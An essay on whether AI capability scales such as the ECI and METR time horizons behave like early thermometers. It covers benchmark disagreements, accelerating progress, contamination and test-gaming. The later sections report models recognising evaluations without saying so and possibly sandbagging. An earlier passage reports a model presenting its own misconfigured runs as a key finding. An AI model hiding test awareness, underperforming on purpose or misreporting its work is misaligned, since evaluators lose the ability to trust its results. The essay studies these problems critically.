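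Hong repeated the exercise in November with the two companies' newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, the same as OpenAI's earlier model and 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two newer models roughly tie on the ECI. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model gained 8 points on the ECI and 17 on the work tasks, while OpenAI's rose on the ECI but did not improve on the tasks. With so few tasks, one or two unusual results could account for much of the difference, so the comparison is better evidence that the ECI can leave something out than of how much it leaves out.

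The work scores don't have equal steps either. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65 per cent doesn't mean 65 per cent of the way to automation, because models may be earning the easier marks. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of its runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Gmelin made a similar mistake when he took the shrinkage of frozen mercury for extreme cold.

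Other tests of professional work give a different order. GDPx has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they call it bad at software engineering. The table compares the two models on four measures. Mowshowitz reports the result on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another scale that combines several benchmarks.

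| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra against Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Roughly tied |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Fable leads at its maximum effort; tied at the setting below |
| GDPx | Astra leads substantially |
| Epoch's own work tasks | Fable leads by 17 points |

Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, and excluded others, such as government and real estate. Epoch chose tasks its own staff do. Neither is a neutral sample of work, so their disagreement doesn't show that one of them is wrong, but it does make it hard to say which of the two models is more capable without specifying the kind of work.

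The same thing happens inside the ECI. Epoch calculates separate versions of the index for mathematics and for software engineering. On the software version, Lee gives Fable 5.1 a score of 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164, the reverse of their order on the full index. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version, which was a record.

The Remote Labor Index tests models on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations. A model's score is the share of projects on which human judges rate its work as good as the paid professional's. The results below are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the ECI scores are from Epoch.

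| Model | ECI | Freelance projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 8.3% |

Fable 5, which has a clear lead on the ECI, is also the best at freelance work. The other two models swap places, but their ECI scores are only a point apart and their intervals overlap. The ECI therefore gave a fair idea of the order. But Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5, which would have been much harder to predict from an ECI lead of about four points.

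When the Remote Labor Index first appeared, the best rate was 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety ran the newer models with a stronger harness, which may explain some of the rise to 15.8 per cent.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The hardest test of agreement between the scales concerns the speed of progress. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Time horizons also began to grow faster that year. The acceleration is probably real if the two scales are independent, but Lewis doubts that they are.

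Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) argues that AI progress really has accelerated. Epoch took four measures and fitted eight kinds of curve to each, using only data up to a certain date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, moved the date forward and repeated the test. On the ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for the rest. Reasoning models first appeared in September 2024, started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

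The fourth measure, based on the benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this may be because recent training has not focused on working under WeirdML's conditions, which give models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

Lewis suggests instead that the tests changed, and that scores rise more steeply with capability on the newer ones. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model has to get every one right. Raising its success rate on single steps from 90 to 95 per cent raises its success rate on the whole task from 35 to 60 per cent. Steady progress will therefore seem to speed up when testers move from short tasks to long ones. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and Lewis finds that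 progress speeds up at about the time models finish the first set and start on the second.

Lewis thinks something similar happened to the ECI. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. By his calculation, the newer benchmarks are about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. As they entered the index, its measure of "general capability" shifted towards what the new models did best. WeirdML is a single benchmark and less steep than these, so we would expect it to show no acceleration. Lewis says the evidence is far from conclusive.

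The argument about steepness is weaker for the ECI than for a simple average of scores, because the ECI's formula allows for differences in slope. Steeper benchmarks exaggerate progress on the ECI only if Epoch's estimates of the slopes are wrong. They may be wrong, because Epoch's method includes a penalty that holds the slopes down. Lewis finds that without the penalty, the newer benchmarks are about twice as steep as the older ones, rather than 1.5 times as steep. If that is right, the index has stretched recent gaps by about a third compared with earlier ones. As a rough estimate, correcting this would reduce the acceleration from 90 per cent to about 40 per cent, which is still substantial.

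Random error doesn't explain the acceleration either. Epoch's interval for the first GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1. Even if GPT-4's true score was at the bottom of that range, progress from it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only about 7 points a year, compared with nearly 18 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

One detail in Epoch's figures favours Lewis. If new tests made progress look faster, non-reasoning models should seem to speed up too. The best non-reasoning models gained about 3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 11 a year from then until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. But this compares only three models, and their uncertainty intervals are so wide that the pace could have been steady throughout.

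Lewis's point about the choice of subjects is harder to answer, and Epoch had accepted part of it four months before his post. Epoch noted that the three measures showing faster progress are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where companies can check answers automatically and so train models more easily. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. Epoch and Lewis therefore agree that models began to improve faster at tasks of this kind, but disagree about whether to call that an acceleration in capability.

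METR has described similar weaknesses in its own measure. It mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but might manage in a year or two, so its choice of tasks depends partly on the models it is testing. METR researcher Tom Cunningham also points out that if the estimates for longer tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025. METR is more confident in the long-run trend, because its tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000 and moderate errors make little difference over such a range.

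An unchanging benchmark that could distinguish stronger models from weaker ones both before and after 2024 would help settle the question. WeirdML comes closest, but it has too few early results.

### Order, gaps and units

The scales agree most on how models rank, at least when the models are far apart. GPT-4 is below GPT-5 on both the ECI and METR's scale, and Fable 5's lead on the ECI carried over to freelance projects. When models are only a few points apart, their order can depend on the subject, the harness or the choice of tasks.

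Lewis observes that people can often rank gaps without being able to measure them, which gives more information than an order but less than an interval scale. The United States is less democratic than Iceland and more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is clearly larger, though nobody has a unit of democracy. Capability scales might support comparisons of this kind, but the ECI and METR's scale don't yet agree on them unless people first decide how to count. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was much smaller than the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 when measured in ECI points or in doublings of METR's time horizon, but it was larger when measured in minutes.

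## Which features of AI have no counterpart in thermometry?

Scales of AI capability may disagree simply because they are new, as scales of temperature did in 1700. But capability may also differ from temperature in ways that better instruments cannot fix. Critics have proposed several such differences.

### Better at what?

Suppose one model scores 80 per cent on writing Python code and 60 on translating Latin, and another scores 65 and 85. The second model leads by 75 to 70 if the two skills count equally, but the first leads by the same score if Python counts three times as much as Latin.

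Two tests can rank the same pair of AI systems in opposite orders, whereas mercury and alcohol thermometers both show the same bath of water as the hotter of two. Regnault's test of thermometers relied on the principle of single value, which holds that a quantity has only one value in a given situation. That principle may be false for capability.

A benchmark gives some skills more weight than others even if nobody intended it to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a simple average over all questions, a lead of 10 percentage points in law adds about 176 correct answers, while a lead of 50 points in chemistry adds only about 152. They see no reason why law should be a better sign of general intelligence than chemistry.

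*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) compares a benchmark score to the result of dipping eight things into a cup of tea, including tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand, and counting how many react. If five do, the tea scores 62.5 per cent. Hotter tea would score higher, but a different set of eight objects would give the same tea a different score.

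One reply is to divide capability into narrower abilities, much as Black divided heat into temperature and quantity of heat. Voudouris and colleagues define a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which depends on how hard the glass must be hit before it breaks. A model's ability at arithmetic would then be how its success rate falls as the numbers get longer or the sums need more steps. An ability this narrow could much more plausibly have a single value, though one model could still be better at short sums and another at long ones.

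Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is another reason to think a single number loses little. But this correlation depends on how companies train their models. A company can train a model heavily on law and neglect chemistry, whereas nobody can heat a bath so that a mercury thermometer rises while an alcohol one falls. General capability is therefore a different kind of quantity from temperature, though narrow abilities may differ from it only in degree.

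### The model and what surrounds it

People measuring temperature usually knew which bath their thermometer was in, but it can be less clear what an AI test is measuring. "The model" can mean the trained network alone, or the network together with its instructions, safety filters and tools. Voudouris and colleagues compare the network with these additions to a glass in a protective box. The glass is still fragile, but dropping the box tests both together. In studies of whether AI helps people do something dangerous, such as hacking, the result also depends on how skilled the people are.

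*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes a case in which it was unclear even which model was being measured. When the testing company Artificial Analysis ran Claude Fable 5 on its Intelligence Index, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered about 8 per cent of the tasks, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis counted those answers. Another company, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included Opus's answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure. If Opus got all of its 8 per cent right, the choice between these two methods would change the score by about 8 points.

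Thermometer makers had this problem to a lesser degree when the stem stuck out of the boiling water and affected the reading. The Royal Society committee solved it by specifying how to arrange the instrument, and AI testers can likewise specify which system they tested. Voudouris and colleagues think no choice of system is right for every purpose. Users care about the whole product, while people checking for dangers may also need to know about the network inside it.

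It is harder to decide whether a model is like one person or like many. Sühr and colleagues note that some researchers treat a model as an individual, while others treat it as a population because different instructions can make it answer as different characters. They also ask what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals.

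This matters for scales such as the ECI, whose estimates depend on which models have taken each benchmark. Voudouris and colleagues object that a model's capability cannot depend on which other models have been tested. Their objection is a good reason not to define capability by such a scale, but an estimate of capability can reasonably change as more data arrive.

### Tests in the training data

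Publishing an AI test can change later models, whereas publishing the boiling point of water does not change the water. This happens because companies train models on text from the internet, which includes tests and their answers. Companies also want high scores, so they have a reason to train models for whatever raises their scores. The nearest thing in thermometry is a cold thermometer cooling the tea it measures, but an experimenter can calculate that effect or warm the thermometer first.

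*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a search for leaked tests in four base models, which continue text but have not yet been trained as assistants. The experimenters gave each model several solved examples and a question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with the official answer, when neither was in the input. They used 20 benchmarks, including a set of programming problems called HumanEval.

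| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Average score, all benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble", from one of the original problems. It drops from first place to last when leaked questions are given no credit. That adjustment is harsh, because a model that has memorized an answer might also have been able to solve the problem. A fair score probably lies between the original and adjusted averages.

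The same paper looks at Terminal-Bench, which checks a model's work with hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and the hidden tests check that each voice stays within a set range. The instructions do not mention these ranges, but when the experimenters asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four. This example is weak evidence by itself, because any harmony textbook gives the standard vocal ranges. But K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks during normal work, while its predecessor did so on only 1. In an earlier audit that the paper cites, Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule even after the auditors changed the task to contradict it.

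Leaked test questions need not change the ranking of models if every model benefits equally. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared the scores of 47 public models on 3,691 questions and on paraphrases of them. A model that has memorised a question should do worse when the wording changes. The rankings from the two versions correlated at 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places.

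This is reassuring about those models, but they are from the generation of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, and ERNIE-5.5-Flash shows that one model can now benefit far more from leaks than its rivals. An interval scale also needs the gaps between models to be right, as well as their order. Leaks that raise every benchmark score equally still distort those gaps, because ten extra points count for more on the ECI near the top of a benchmark than in the middle.

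Developers can look for leaked benchmark problems directly because they have the training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents open-source models, scanned all of their training data for overlaps with 208 benchmarks. In the worst-affected part of the data, 0.026 per cent of documents matched. Even a low percentage can matter, since a handful of documents could contain all 164 problems in HumanEval. But the developers also removed the documents that matched the 18 benchmarks on which they report results.

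### Training for the test

A company can train a model for a test without using the test's questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared models' success rates on 89 coding tasks and on slightly altered versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro's rate fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent on the altered tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent. Some of the drop may have occurred because the altered tasks were harder. Xiao and Cheng found that on one benchmark, paraphrasing lowered scores by about 21 points even for models they treated as uncontaminated.

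*How to game the METR plot* makes a similar complaint about time horizons. In 2025 the best models had horizons of between one and four hours, and METR's suite then had only 14 tasks of that length. According to published descriptions, many of these were cybersecurity contest or machine learning tasks, which companies were already training models to do. A company could therefore have raised its model's horizon without meaning to. In the comments, a METR researcher showed that the exponential trend still holds when other curves are used. The post's author accepted this but still thought the choice of topics was a problem.

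Tests also change in response to models, since test makers write questions that current models fail. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that how informative a score is depends on the benchmark's age, how hard its questions are and how widely they have spread. Easy questions are more likely to leak, so the useful information comes from the few hard ones that remain. Wedgwood also designed his clay gauge around the kilns he wanted to measure, but potters did not fire their kilns to get a good reading on it.

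### Recognising a test

Some models can detect when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether its purpose was to solve a practical problem or to assess an AI. The score is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real session, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

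This measure has its own problems. Questions that suited one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those written by Claude models as more like real use. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat the scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted.

A model may also notice a test and behave as usual. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another that found that recognising a test and acting on it vary independently. Testers cannot rely on a model to say when it recognises a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 often recognises evaluations and does not always say so.

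Some test results have already proved unusable because models recognised that they were being tested. Anthropic withheld full results from tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the chance to commit blackmail and other crimes. The model had remarked so often that the scenarios were tests that Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess another model for the same reason. Both cases concern behaviour rather than capability, but a model that recognises a capability test could also deliberately score below its real ability.

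A model can also mistake an ungraded task for a test. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes a model that kept reasoning about a "grader" in biology tasks, even when there was none.

People who set exams for humans are familiar with most of these problems, since pupils cram and know when they are being tested. Thermometry offers no comparable experience because water does not respond to the purpose of a measurement, and this is the clearest difference in kind between measuring temperature and measuring AI. New questions and secret tests reduce these problems only until the questions leak or companies learn what kind of task to expect.

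### Agreeing on what is hotter

People trusted the first thermoscopes because everyone already agreed that fire is hotter than snow. People agree less about capability. Voudouris and colleagues cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that nearly half were meant to measure something whose definition was disputed or missing. Sühr and colleagues imagine putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot was dead. Likewise, an intelligence test made for people may give a model a score without measuring what it measures in people.

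People do agree about clear cases, however, and few would deny that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-3. Judging temperature by touch also failed in doubtful cases, such as caves that feel warm in winter. Sühr and colleagues report that when researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, the models' scores changed but their ranking did not. They add that this stability requires models trained on the same data.

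Disagreements about close cases are harder to compare with thermometry. Two people who disagree about a bowl of lukewarm water can assume that it has one temperature and that at least one of them is wrong, but a programmer and a Latin translator who disagree about which model is better may both be right, because the answer depends on the task. Otherwise, disagreements about models differ from disagreements about temperature only in degree.

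### Months instead of centuries

Thermometer makers had 250 years to develop their instruments, and ice melted at the same temperature throughout. About a month after METR enlarged its suite of tasks, one model was nearly too capable for the suite to measure. Models can also change between two tests. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* points out that this makes it harder to check a test's reliability by repeating it, because a different result may mean that the model has changed, not that the test is unreliable.

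Thermometry was slow partly because its experiments were slow. De Luc shook one flask for four weeks to get the air out, while an AI tester can often repeat a benchmark overnight. If progress depends more on the number of corrections than on the number of years, AI researchers could make many corrections in a short time. Anyone who keeps a copy of an open model's files can also test it again years later. The difference in speed is one of degree, and slowness is still a serious problem for tests that depend on people, because timing someone on a month-long task takes a month however quickly the models improve.

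### Exact copies and controlled changes

In some ways AI is easier to experiment on than water. De Luc could not be sure that two flasks held equal amounts of dissolved air. An AI researcher can make exact copies of a model, start every attempt from the same state, and repeat a test hundreds of times without the model getting tired or remembering earlier attempts. Psychologists cannot do this with people. But outsiders can be sure they are testing the same model only if its files are public, because a company can alter a model that people reach through its website. Running one model a thousand times on one task gives a precise success rate for that task but little information about how it would do on another.

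Researchers can also change one thing at a time. Sühr and colleagues give the example of reordering the options in a multiple-choice question to see whether the same model answers differently. Before comparing models, researchers can give them all the same extra training on a type of task, so that none benefits from having had more practice.

Xiao and Cheng checked their method of detecting leaks using results from models that earlier researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. After one pass through the questions, these models scored 6.2 percentage points higher on the original wording than on paraphrases, once Xiao and Cheng had corrected for differences in difficulty. With the standard amount of training, the gap was 18.7 points. Models trained only on legitimate practice questions showed no such advantage. This check is like testing a thermometer in a bath of known temperature,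 which the first thermometer makers could not do. It works for leaks because researchers can control how much of a test a model sees, but nobody knows how to give a model a known amount of general capability.

AI also offers at least one regular law. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and their average error falls smoothly as developers use more computation in training. A common formula is

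L = L₀ + A/Fᵃ,

where L is the error, F is the amount of computation, and L₀, A and a are constants that researchers fit to the data. If a is 0.05, ten times as much computation cuts the part of the error above L₀ by about 11 per cent, whether the model is small or large.

Prediction error might be to capability what air pressure was to temperature, a quantity that people can measure exactly and that changes with the one they want to know. But they would still need the law that connects prediction error to capability. Sühr and colleagues warn that benchmarks may agree with one another because they all reflect model size and the amount of training data, and that calling this common factor "intelligence" could be misleading. Later training can also make a model much better at solving problems without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

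### Does theory have to come first?

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should state a theory of capability before they interpret any scores, because a score is evidence of capability only under some theory of what capability is. They analysed the results of seven open models in four ways. One was a simple average of correct answers. Another estimated an underlying ability, adjusting for the difficulty of each question. The other two assumed that the tasks draw on separate skills, such as social reasoning.

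The first two methods ranked the models in mostly the same order. But one model that was equally accurate on two tasks received a lower ability estimate on one of them because that task's questions were easier. Estimates of social reasoning rose markedly when the analysis included knowledge of the world as a separate skill, because a lack of knowledge could then account for some wrong answers.

Voudouris and colleagues write that "any proper measurement starts with a theory". They want researchers to say in advance what makes a task hard, because otherwise "difficult" only means that models tend to fail. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) adds that every benchmark already contains theoretical assumptions, which affect what researchers recognise as progress.

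Good thermometers came long before a good theory of temperature, which counts against the strongest version of this view. Voudouris and colleagues accept that early thermometry advanced with mistaken theories. They say this was possible because researchers made their assumptions explicit, so that others could improve them.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because "theory" can mean a few stated assumptions or a full account of what capability is. Thermometry needed only a few assumptions, such as Regnault's assumption that a bath has one temperature. Jo and Wilson mostly ask for assumptions too. They say that no theory of capability is strictly better than the others, and their examples are statistical models, not explanations of intelligence. In reply to people who see benchmarks as practical tools that need no theory, they argue that even a practical tool involves deciding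 which differences in performance matter and which are noise.

Thermometry is only one case, and people study it because it succeeded. It shows that a full theory can come after measurement, but temperature was a single quantity, so instruments built without a theory could still give consistent readings. AI researchers cannot assume that capability is a single quantity, but they can still test small assumptions about what makes tasks difficult without a theory of intelligence. For example, they can vary the number of digits in sums and see whether a model's success rate falls steadily as the numbers get longer. If the model fails at many short sums and solves long ones, something other than length makes sums hard for it.
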